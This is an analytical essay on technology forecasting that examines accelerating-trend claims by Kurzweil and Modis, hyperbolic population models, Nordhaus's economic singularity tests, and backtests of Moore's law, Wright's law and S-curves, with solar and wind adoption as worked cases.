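Official records are an imperfect measure of what aircraft can do. Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds* mentions that several pilots flew the SR-71 faster outside official attempts. But the air force flew the aircraft only until 1998, so counting those flights would not add decades of later growth.

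Whether the trend in air speed continued depends on whether rockets count as the same technology as aircraft. Kelly describes how the US Air Force plotted the speeds of the fastest air vehicles in 1953, extrapolated the curve, and found that it would reach orbital speed within four years. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and a satellite in low orbit travels at about 28,000 km/h. The forecast was an impressive success, given that it ignored the limits of existing aircraft, but it is a single case, and people retell it because it succeeded. If rockets count, the trend continued for another few years, but they did not replace jets for ordinary flight.

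In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen presents transport as part of a general acceleration. He compares times for circling the globe: more than two years for Magellan's voyage, 80 days in Jules Verne's novel, two weeks by plane in 1945 and less than a day by supersonic aircraft. These examples show an enormous increase in speed over four centuries, but not that speeds are still increasing, because supersonic aircraft were already flying in the 1970s.

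### When should a forecaster expect a successor?

A successor is most likely when a rival technology already works and has room to improve. Nordhaus's dates show such overlaps in computing. Transistor computers appeared in 1956, five years before the last vacuum-tube machine in his data, and microprocessors appeared in 1971, eight years before the last machine with separate transistors. A forecaster in 1960 could therefore have named the next technology and estimated its potential, with much more evidence than someone who expects an unknown invention to arrive on time.

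Physical limits differ between functions. Kelly noticed that his examples of exponential growth all involve working at a smaller scale. Smaller transistors used less material and energy, so engineers could improve several characteristics at once. A faster aircraft, by contrast, needs more energy and has to withstand more heat. This may explain why successor technologies were easier to find for computers than for aircraft. However, Kelly chose his examples because they grew exponentially, and he did not test the idea on a representative sample.

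Someone must also be willing to pay for the successor. Kurzweil expects pressure to grow near a limit, which is plausible when demand is strong, but demand alone cannot make a successor physically possible. Kelly points out that batteries did not improve as fast as chips, even though manufacturers and investors wanted them to. In other cases, demand fades first. Lanier draws a biological parallel with the dinosaurs, whose competition over size ended and was replaced by other kinds of competition.

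The history of computing is too short to establish these conditions as a law. Its five kinds of hardware provide only four transitions. If each transition had an 80 percent chance of success, four in a row would succeed about 41 percent of the time, and ten in a row only 11 percent. Computing is also famous because its transitions succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often they fail elsewhere. A forecaster can reasonably extend a trend beyond the ceiling of today's technology when a specific successor is already improving and has buyers. Without such a successor, the forecast depends on an invention whose date and ceiling nobody knows.

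## Does technology as a whole follow one accelerating trend?

Kurzweil's broad claim covers all technology, not just computing. Testing it requires a total for inventions as different as ploughs, antibiotics and search engines. Such a total has no natural unit, because measures like calculations per second and harvest size cannot be added together.

An index could average growth rates instead, but the result would depend on the weights. Suppose computing doubles every 2 years and crop yields double every 50. An index that weights them equally doubles about every 4 years, while one that gives computing a weight of 1 percent doubles about every 40 years.

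Modis would prefer to measure complexity, but *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) concedes that complexity has no universal definition and that nobody can measure it directly. Researchers therefore use substitutes, mainly world population and output, productivity, and lists of historical milestones.

### How the milestone charts work

Kurzweil's chart *Countdown to Singularity* plots major events since the origin of life. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Events from a billion years ago are hundreds of millions of years apart, while those of the last century are decades apart.

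Another version of Kurzweil's chart uses data that Modis published in 2002. Modis collected 302 events and merged each cluster of dates into a single milestone, which left 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He describes his sources as thirteen independent timelines, but in the 2012 chapter Modis admits that only twelve of the fifteen he used were independent. He supplied the dates for one of them, another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the data came from a biology professor's class assignment.

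Modis then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is therefore

ΔC = I / Δt

where I is the same for every milestone and Δt is the time to the next. The only data in this formula are dates. A milestone followed by another after 50 years counts as twice as much change as one followed by another after 100 years, whatever either of them did for human life.

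Analysts have fitted several curves to these milestones. Modis compared a logistic with an exponential, using the milestone's number in the sequence instead of calendar time. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that a hyperbola fits almost perfectly. With t as the calendar year, the number of milestones per year is

2.054 / (2029 − t)

which becomes infinite in 2029. The table gives the milestones each curve predicts after the internet, which Modis dates to 1995. The dates for the hyperbola follow from Korotayev's formula.

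| Curve | Next milestones |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 2033, 2078, 2146 |
| Exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| Hyperbola | 2012, 2020, 2024, 2027 |

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis argued that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, 14 years after the exponential's date for the next milestone and ten years before the logistic's. By 2023, the exponential predicts five milestones, the hyperbola two and the logistic none. A single new milestone therefore counts against the exponential, but it is equally far from the other two forecasts. However, Modis decided what counted as a milestone, and a supporter of the exponential could nominate smartphones or gene editing.

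### Has the rate of change already peaked?

In the 2025 paper, Modis fitted a new curve to 14 milestones in human history, from the use of fire to AI. He derived the milestones from 128 events, including 25 that he got from ChatGPT, then checked and edited. The curve peaks around the time of AI, and Modis expects the next milestone in 2050–52 and the following one in 2085–92.

The milestones themselves show no decline. In the 2026 version of the list, the gaps from the Renaissance onward are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and none of the 13 gaps is longer than the one before it. The only evidence for a peak is that the gaps have recently shrunk more slowly, and adding or removing one recent milestone could change that pattern. Modis now calls the method a heuristic, not a precise measure.

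Studies of other lists have reached different conclusions. Sandberg mentions an equation by Gerald Hawkins for fundamental shifts in human thinking, which is based on five data points and converges on 2053. D. J. LePoire fitted logistic curves to discoveries in physics and placed the midpoint in 1925. Robert Aunger found that the gaps between major transitions had shrunk over history but levelled off in the last century. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, also describes a cosmic phase lasting billions of years in which development slowed.

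### Do people simply remember recent events better?

People know more about recent events and may find them more dramatic. In the 2012 chapter, Modis wrote that this alone might explain the pattern in his milestones. He asked whether anyone in a thousand years would know what the internet was.

The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows how the effect would work. Suppose someone chooses events from a very long period at equal distances on a logarithmic timeline, for example 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is 90 percent of the time between the earlier event and the present, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart even if the true pace of change never varied.

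This predicts that the gap after each milestone will be a fairly constant share of the time between that milestone and the present. The table tests this on some of Modis's original 28 milestones.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of time to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 46% |
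| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Modern physics | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Across all 27 gaps, the median share is 51 percent, and all but one of the shares fall between 35 and 75 percent. The list therefore looks much as if its compilers had spaced events evenly on a logarithmic scale.

This doesn't prove that memory created the pattern, because genuine hyperbolic growth would look the same. In Korotayev's formula, each gap is 49 percent of the time remaining until 2029. Korotayev points out that Alexander Panov compiled a similar list in Moscow without knowing of Modis's work, but that doesn't settle the question, because both men were looking back from around 2000.

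If the growth is real, milestones should soon arrive every few months, whereas if it comes from memory, a list written in 2100 will show events crowding around 2100. The hyperbola predicts three milestones between the internet and the end of 2024, but Modis counts only one. With so few events, this is only weak evidence that the growth comes from memory.

Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the present in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) and concluded that the Singularity should be imminent, not 40 years away. According to Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), the extended line implied about one major innovation a week by early 2006. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil called the extension invalid because the time axis was logarithmic. He wrote that the charts were only meant to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated.

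Kurzweil is right that a logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches the present, let alone the future, so the charts can't support a forecast. That leaves the claim that technology accelerated in the past, but the charts could show this pattern because people remember recent events better than older ones.

Modis answers the memory objection in the 2025 paper by arguing that people are unlikely to forget the most important events, and that his fit depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting. This defence is reasonable for the older entries but weaker for the recent ones, because nobody can yet know whether the internet will seem as important in 500 years as the printing press does now.

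### Hyperbolic growth in world population

Population is a much less subjective measure than a list of milestones, and for most of history it probably depended on technology, since better farming could feed more people. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* whose title named a "Doomsday": Friday, 13 November 2026. Sandberg cites it among several studies that fitted population with a hyperbola:

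N(t) = C / (T − t)

Here N is population, C is a constant and T is the date at which N would become infinite. The percentage growth rate is N/C, so it doubles whenever the population doubles, and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for this kind of growth. As Sandberg describes it, the model has three parts:

1. Output depends on technology, A, and population, L, with diminishing returns: Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1.
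2. Output per person stays at subsistence level, so any improvement in technology leads to more people instead of higher incomes.
3. More people produce more inventions, and inventions build on existing technology, so A grows at the rate BL, where B is a constant.

Together these give

dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α] L²

which is hyperbolic growth. Kremer tested the model on historical data and found that the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to population.

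Population stopped following the curve in about 1970. With T in November 2026 and a population of 3 billion in 1960, the formula gives 6 billion in 1993, 8 billion in about 2001 and 12 billion in 2010. The actual population reached 6 billion in 1999 and 8 billion in 2022. The formula requires the percentage growth rate to rise as population grows, but the rate has fallen.

The second assumption in Kremer's model is the obvious one to fail, because once families have fewer children as they grow richer, better technology raises incomes instead of population. Sandberg mentions related explanations by S. P. Kapitza, who modified the hyperbola to allow for limits on human reproduction, and by Heylighen, who argued that parents had begun to invest more in each child.

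The population record shows that a superexponential trend can fit data for a very long time and then fail within a generation. But the population trend ended because fertility changed, so its end doesn't show that technology slowed down.

Slower population growth could still affect technology later, if fewer people means fewer inventors. Modis notes that population growth, measured in people added per year, peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak of his complexity curve. He suggests that this gap is roughly the time a newborn needs to start contributing. The gap is weak evidence, because the complexity curve's decline is only a forecast.

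### Is world output one trend or several?

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) found that a combination of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, described two million years of world output reasonably well. Sandberg gives their doubling times as 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, and reports that a hyperbola fitted worse than the combination.

In Hanson's account, the growth rate is roughly constant within each era and changes quickly between eras. This supports acceleration over the long run, but in jumps rather than continuously. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, another transition should come during the twenty-first century, but that forecast rests on only two previous transitions. The fitted rate for the industrial era also seems too high, since doubling every 6.3 years means growth of about 12 percent a year, far above anything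 the world economy has sustained.

The oldest figures are also uncertain. Hanson started from a series by Brad De Long, who used population data to extend world output into prehistory. Ancient output and population are therefore not independent evidence of acceleration.

The growth rate of a sum of exponentials can rise even though each one grows at a constant rate. Suppose an economy produces 99 units of one good, growing at 1 percent a year, and 1 unit of another, growing at 10 percent. Total output grows at 1.1 percent a year at first, 4.8 percent after 50 years and 9.8 percent after 100 years. The rate rises only because the faster-growing good becomes a larger share of the total. Superexponential growth in output is therefore compatible with the realist view that each technology has its own rate.

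### What would count as a singularity?

Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". The table shows what each implies about growth.

| Meaning | Growth |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or superexponential |
| Self-improving technology | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
| Intelligence explosion | Strong feedback, but few worked-out models |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Even linear progress could be enough |
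| Prediction horizon | No particular curve |
| Phase transition to a new form of organisation | Usually no particular curve |
| Complexity disaster | Superexponential until a crisis |
| Inflection point | Logistic, with growth starting to slow |
| Infinite progress | Infinite at a finite date |

Modis appears in this list as a proponent of the inflection point, although he wrote a chapter arguing that the Singularity, in Kurzweil's sense, cannot happen. He expects the rate of change to slow down instead.

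Changing one assumption can also turn one growth model into another. Kurzweil's model assumes that spending on computers rises at a fixed exponential rate. Sandberg points out that if spending also rose in response to growing knowledge, the same equations would produce infinite growth at a finite date, an outcome Kurzweil rejects.

Evidence for one meaning therefore may not apply to another. A long acceleration in world output would support accelerating change but not infinite progress. Sandberg also thinks historical data on the rate of change probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves, because that process might not have started yet. A machine that improved linearly could overtake humans without any earlier acceleration in technology as a whole.

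### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (Nordhaus, 2015) tests an economic version of the idea, in which progress in computing and AI eventually makes the whole economy grow much faster. Nordhaus built a growth model with this property and looked for signs that the change was approaching. In the 2021 version, Nordhaus contrasts this idea with a long tradition of economists who expected growth to slow.

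His key question is how easily information can replace other things, both in what people buy and in how firms produce it. Suppose the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year. If people buy 40 percent more of it each year in response, their spending on computing falls by 2 percent. Computing then becomes a smaller part of the economy, and its progress adds less and less to total growth. If they buy 60 percent more each year, spending rises by 12 percent and computing may eventually dominate the economy.

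Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes Nordhaus's demand-side test, which is whether products such as games, films and computers are likely to absorb most of what people spend. If people still spend most of their money on housing, food and care, cheaper computing cannot transform total consumption by itself.

Other tests concern production. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post, summarises six of them. The first is productivity growth, which should speed up as a singularity approaches but has been slowing down. The second is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and software. That share should approach 100 percent if information capital can replace workers almost completely.

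Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near, which according to the post means not before 2100. The productivity result is good evidence that the economy was not already accelerating. The date is less certain because it assumes that the measured trends will continue, and a singularity would break those trends. The tests also predate the most capable AI systems.

They are still a useful check on Kurzweil's argument. Nordhaus found that computing had some of the fastest sustained progress on record, but decades of that progress did not produce steadily accelerating productivity. Exponential growth in one technology, even an important one, need not spread to the rest of the economy.

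### Could economic data be missing the acceleration?

Defenders of an accelerating trend can reply that official statistics miss improvements in quality. This is partly true. The official price index for computers fell only about a third as fast as Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of computing power. If computing makes up 2 percent of the economy and the statistics miss this entire difference, true growth would be about 0.8 percentage points a year higher than reported.

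That is a large error, but a constant error would not hide acceleration. The missing amount would have to grow every year, and by enough to outweigh the measured slowdown. This might happen if people switched to products whose quality is harder to measure, such as free online services. But defenders would need to estimate both those gains and the ones statisticians missed in earlier periods, when electric light and antibiotics were new.

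Proponents of a single accelerating trend can argue that the benefits of a technology arrive late because firms need time to reorganise their work around it. This explains why a recent invention has not yet raised productivity, but it is less convincing for computing as a whole, which has improved rapidly since 1945. A fixed delay of 30 years would postpone the acceleration in productivity without preventing it, so it should have appeared from about 1975. The argument works better if computing has only recently become a large enough part of the economy to affect total productivity. Nordhaus's approach of following spending and capital shares can test that.

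Better statistics could therefore change the conclusion about whether progress is accelerating, but they could not establish a universal exponential, because different patterns of growth can produce the same total. In an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, every industry may grow by 2 percent, or half the economy may grow by 4 percent while the other half does not grow at all. Growth in world output became much faster after farming began and again after industrialization, which is evidence for acceleration over thousands of years. Neither the milestones nor the economic data show that this acceleration has continued through recent decades, and Modis's curve does not establish that it has ended permanently.

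## Which forecasting methods have worked on past technologies?

Forecasters can backtest a method by hiding the later part of a historical series, predicting it from the earlier part, and comparing the prediction with what happened. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the complete record, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* found that specialists had not agreed on a best method, since the right choice depends on the field, the users and the available data. Forecasters can still use backtests on costs and adoption to rank some methods.

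### The main methods

The generalised Moore's law, which makes improvement depend only on time, works for cost as well as performance. If y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is the number of years since the start, and y₀ is the starting cost, then

y = y₀ exp(−μt)

where μ is the rate at which cost falls.

Wright's law makes improvement depend on experience. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of aircraft. If x is cumulative production, meaning all the units ever made, then

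y = B x^(−w)

where B is a constant and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of x lowers cost by the same percentage. When w is 0.33, that percentage is about 20.

A random walk with drift is a version of Moore's law that treats random shocks differently:

ln y(t) = ln y(t−1) − μ + n(t)

Here n(t) is the shock in year t. Suppose a shortage of materials raises a product's price by 20 percent. A forecaster who fits a fixed trend line expects the price to return to the line. A forecaster who uses a random walk starts from the higher price and applies the usual rate of decline.

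S-curve fitting adds a ceiling, which the forecaster has to estimate along with the growth rate and the timing.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Past costs or performance | Cost and performance, if conditions stay similar |
| Wright's law | Past costs, past production and a forecast of production | Cost, especially when production may change |
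| Random walk with drift | Past costs or performance | Cost and performance, with an error band |
| S-curve | Past adoption and an estimate of the ceiling | Adoption, or performance with a known limit |

### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. The series covered 10 to 39 years. The researchers tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four alternatives:

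- Goddard's law, in which cost depends on annual production, because large factories are cheaper per unit
- a law by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which combines annual and cumulative production
- a law by Nordhaus, which combines time and cumulative production
- Wright's law with a delay of one year

They fitted each law to only the data from before a given date, used it to forecast every later year in the series, and repeated this for other dates. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted as the same size of error as a forecast of half.

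Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, and the law by Sinclair and colleagues did worse at long ones. Nordhaus's law matched past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. These last two laws each combine two causes, and the extra parameter this requires made their forecasts worse, probably by fitting noise.

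Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to forecast them. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

### Why time and production give similar forecasts

In 1979, Devendra Sahal pointed out that Wright's law turns into Moore's law when cumulative production grows exponentially. If production grows at rate r, then x is proportional to exp(rt), and substituting this into Wright's law gives a cost that falls exponentially at the rate

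μ = w × r

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) provides the figures to check this for solar panels. Cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year and w was 0.380, which gives a μ of 0.121. The rate they measured directly from prices was also 0.121.

Lafond and colleagues then ran a backtest on 51 technologies. Wright's law had the large advantage of using actual production figures for the years being forecast, but it only slightly outperformed Moore's law. They explain that cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years and usually looks much like a steady exponential. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which could easily cancel Wright's small lead.

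The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. Suppose solar factories stopped expanding and made the same number of modules every year. Under Moore's law, prices would still fall by 23 percent every 2.2 years. Under Wright's law, the next 23 percent fall would take about 3 years, the second about 6, and the third about 13. An S-curve in adoption can therefore slow the fall in cost even if the technology is far from any physical limit.

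Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such slowdowns to tell which law would forecast them better. The direction of cause and effect between production and cost is also uncertain. Firms may learn to cut costs as they produce more, but lower costs also attract buyers and so raise production. This matters to a government considering a subsidy for solar panels, because buying more panels makes them cheaper only if production itself lowers the cost.

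### How quickly do forecasts go wrong?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a random walk with drift should be. If the yearly shocks are independent, the expected squared error, measured in logarithms, is approximately

K² (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, τ, grows because shocks accumulate. The second, τ²/m, grows because any mistake in the estimated rate is repeated every year. (The formula leaves out a correction for small samples.)

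The next table converts this into a typical error factor for a technology with a K of 0.15, the value for solar modules. A factor of 2 means the true cost is typically twice or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because the shocks are not independent. An unusually good year tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond added this correlation to the model, it matched the errors at nearly all horizons. However, they chose the strength of the correlation to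 fit those same errors, so the close match is partly a result of the fitting.

The forecasts improved when they used longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes that the data allowed, as expected if each technology improves at a fairly constant rate. But at long horizons costs tended to be higher than predicted, so progress was slower than the exponential implied. This is weak evidence of levelling off, because the bias was statistically significant only at horizons beyond 11 years, which few series were long enough to cover.

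Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 of their 66 technologies from the test, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no significant decline over the whole record. Someone forecasting from six years of data could not have known which technologies to exclude. The error formula is therefore more trustworthy for a technology with a long record of improvement than for a promising new one.

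### A worked forecast for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules in 2030. In 2013, a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Prices had fallen at a rate of about 0.10 a year, with a K of 0.15, and the record contained 33 yearly changes. The forecast for 17 years ahead takes four steps:

1. The median price is 0.82 × exp(−0.10 × 17), or about $0.15 per watt.
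2. The expression τ + τ²/m equals 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8. Allowing for correlated shocks raises this to 47.4.
3. The typical logarithmic error is 0.15 × √47.4, or 1.03.
4. A 95 percent band extends 1.96 times this error in each direction, which means dividing and multiplying the median by 7.6. The band runs from $0.02 to $1.13.

The estimated chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5 percent. A single-line forecast of $0.15 would not have shown this risk or the chance that the price would fall to a few cents.

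The same calculation for 2024 gives a median of $0.27 and a band from $0.06 to $1.24. Standard modules sold wholesale for roughly $0.10 per watt in late 2024, or a little under $0.08 in 2013 dollars. The price fell much faster than the median forecast but stayed inside the band.

### How accurate are S-curve forecasts of adoption?

In chapter 4 of the 2026 thesis, Wagenvoort and co-authors backtested S-curves on their 120 mature technologies. They used the common adoption curve with a β of 2/3, the logistic curve and the Gompertz curve. For each technology, they cut the data off at 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of the eventual ceiling and forecast the rest. Only 68 technologies had enough observations for a forecast from the 5 percent cutoff.

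The forecasts were Bayesian. They combined a starting range of plausible values for the ceiling, growth rate, timing and noise with the data to produce a probability distribution instead of a single curve. The table shows median errors, converted to factors, for forecasts made when a technology had reached 5 percent of its ceiling.

| Adoption level forecast | Common curve (β = 2/3) | Logistic | Gompertz |
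|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ceiling | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The chapter describes these errors as typically within a factor of two, but for the common curve that is true only of the shortest forecasts. A 2.4-fold error at the ceiling is still respectable when the technology had yet to grow 20-fold. The backtest compares S-curves only with one another, so it doesn't show how much they improve on an exponential over short periods.

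Forecasts generally improved as more of the curve became visible. Near the ceiling, however, forecasts from 5 percent were more accurate than those from 10 or 25 percent. Wagenvoort and co-authors suspect this happened because they allowed a very wide range of ceilings at the start.

They also checked calibration, meaning whether events given a 90 percent chance happened about 90 percent of the time. Adoption exceeded the upper end of the unadjusted forecasts too often, so they widened the distributions, stretching the upper half more than the lower. At 5 percent of the ceiling, the largest gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 30 percentage points before the adjustment. It fell to about 14 points when they set the adjustment for each technology using only the other technologies.

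The Gompertz curve did well at short range but poorly at long range. Its growth rate falls from the start, so its forecasts were systematically too low. Its largest calibration gap was about 60 percentage points before widening and 38 afterwards. Widening could not correct the low forecasts because it does not move the median.

They also tried the Bass model, a popular choice for forecasting sales of new products. It divides buyers into those who act independently and those who imitate others:

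growth in adoption = (p + qY/L)(L − Y)

where Y is current adoption, L is the ceiling, p is the strength of independent adoption and q is the strength of imitation. Its forecasts were far too low and very poorly calibrated. But Wagenvoort and co-authors used starting assumptions designed for their own curve, so they draw no strong conclusion about the Bass model in general.

The results favour the common curve, but the test wasn't fully independent because the value of β, the assumptions about noise and the starting ranges all came from the same 120 technologies. The sample also contains only mature technologies, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about those that fail early.

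### Solar and wind power

Solar power is the best-known case in which forecasters expected an S-curve to flatten too soon. Year after year, the main projections of the International Energy Agency (IEA) showed annual installations staying roughly level, but installations kept rising. In 2017, Lafond and colleagues noted that academic and professional forecasts still generally assumed that deployment would slow, for reasons such as the difficulty of storing electricity for the night. These obstacles were real, but nobody had shown that they would slow deployment at the scale solar had then reached.

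An exponential forecast would also be wrong if extended far enough. Solar produced 1.9 petawatt-hours (PWh, or trillion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, and its output was growing by roughly 30 percent a year. At that rate it would reach about 1,700 PWh in 2050, more than 20 times all the useful energy the world consumes today. Growth must slow before then, but forecasters disagree about when.

Wagenvoort and co-authors applied their method to both solar and wind. The brackets in the table contain 90 percent intervals.

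| | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2024 | 1.9 PWh | Just over 2 PWh |
| Recent growth per year | About 30% | About 20% |
| Estimated share of ceiling reached | 2.2% (0.3–14%) | 43% (12–63%) |
| Forecast for 2050 | 80 PWh (13–470) | 5 PWh (4–17) |

The two technologies produce similar amounts of energy, but their forecasts differ 16-fold because solar growth is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential, while wind shows early signs of slowing. The solar interval is wide for the same reason. If solar has reached 14 percent of its ceiling, the ceiling is about 14 PWh, less than half of the world's present electricity generation. If it has reached only 0.3 percent, the ceiling is over 600 PWh.

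The upper part of this range is hard to believe. The median of 80 PWh is about equal to all the useful energy the world consumes today. If total demand keeps growing by 2 percent a year, it will reach roughly 134 PWh by 2050, so 470 PWh would be more than three times what the world would use. The model uses only past solar output, so it ignores demand, competition and storage costs. Adding a limit based on demand would remove much of the upper tail without changing the conclusion that solar still has a lot of room to grow.

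The wind forecast has the opposite weakness, because its median requires growth to slow sharply and soon. At 20 percent a year, wind would reach 5 PWh in about five years. Fitted ceilings are often too low, and the thesis gives wind a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding 40 PWh in 2050. However, cost trends provide some independent support for the contrast between solar and wind. In the data used by Lafond and colleagues, each doubling of cumulative production lowered the price of solar modules by 23 percent and that of wind turbines by only about 5 percent.

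Official scenarios still assume much less solar than the thesis predicts. Among the 1,837 scenarios in the sixth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the typical figure for 2050 is 7.7 PWh, about a tenth of Wagenvoort's median. Even in the IEA's plan for net-zero emissions, solar growth slows. Capacity rises from 2.2 terawatts in 2024 to 12.5 in 2035, but the plan implies growth of only 7 percent a year from 2035 to 2040 and 3 percent a year in the decade after that. Scenarios are meant to describe ways to reach a goal, not to predict, but policymakers who treat them as the range of likely outcomes would probably underestimate solar.

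### The track records of Kurzweil and Modis

Kurzweil has published many predictions with specific dates, and Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Sigmoids behaving badly*, organised two assessments of them. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the forecasts for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true, 46 percent were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. A separate group of volunteers was stricter, with 30 percent of ratings true and 57 percent false. Kurzweil's own count was 127 correct out of 147.

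Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020, when 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. They rated a statement plainly false more than half of the time, so accuracy fell as the forecast horizon grew from 10 to 20 years.

A score of 42 percent is better than it sounds, because many of the predictions were specific and unlikely to come true by chance. But most were about products and habits, not growth rates. For example, Kurzweil expected people to create most text by dictation in 2009. Computers did become much faster, but people kept typing. The scores are good evidence that a hardware trend doesn't show when people will adopt a particular use of the hardware, but they are only weak evidence about the trend itself.

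Modis made fewer predictions of this kind, but some of the slowdowns he forecast can be checked. American internet use and the number of transistors per chip have both passed his ceilings. He assumed that transistors per chip would rise only about eightfold. When his chapter appeared in 2012, one of the largest chips was Nvidia's GK110 graphics processor, with 7.1 billion transistors. An eightfold rise would have meant a ceiling of about 57 billion, but Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, had 80 billion.

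Modis expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013. Instead, growth averaged about 2.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, up from about 1.8 percent in the previous 12 years. The earlier period included a severe recession, so the increase doesn't show a lasting acceleration.

These few examples aren't a systematic score like Armstrong's, so they can't establish which man is the better forecaster. In these examples, Kurzweil tended to expect changes in daily life too early, and Modis expected growth to stop too soon. The IEA made the same kind of error as Modis when it forecast solar, though it didn't fit a logistic curve.

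### What should a forecaster do with a new technology?

A forecaster should first choose one measure and keep to it. For cost or performance, the simplest defensible forecast starts from the latest value and continues the average past rate of change. Cumulative production is worth adding if there is reason to expect production to speed up or slow down, but other variables should be added only if they improve the forecasts in a backtest.

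The length of the record limits how far ahead forecasts are reliable. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the error from misestimating the growth rate exceeds the error from random shocks once the forecast horizon, τ, is longer than m, the number of yearly changes used to estimate that rate. Six years of data give five yearly changes, so forecasts based on them are much less reliable beyond about five years.

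Data from other technologies can help estimate K when a technology's own record is short. Farmer and Lafond found that K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, so fast-improving technologies are also less predictable. If a new technology's cost has been falling at a rate of 0.30 a year for six years, its K should be about 0.25, and a five-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of at least 2.2. Over those five years, the trend would cut the cost by a factor of 4.5. It is therefore fairly safe to predict that the cost will fall, but risky to rely on the full reduction.

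An adoption forecast needs a ceiling, but the ceiling should not come mainly from early data. A forecaster can estimate a range for how many people or how much demand the technology could ever serve, then make forecasts using several ceilings within that range. If the forecasts for the next five years are all about the same, the choice of ceiling doesn't matter over that period. Otherwise, the forecaster should report the spread of forecasts, and widen it if the method's past ranges were too narrow.

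## What shape does measured AI progress have?

Choosing one measure is harder for AI than for solar panels, because AI capability has no natural unit. Researchers usually give models a fixed set of problems, called a benchmark, and report the percentage each model solves. No model can solve more than 100 percent, so every benchmark score must eventually flatten, even if the models keep improving.

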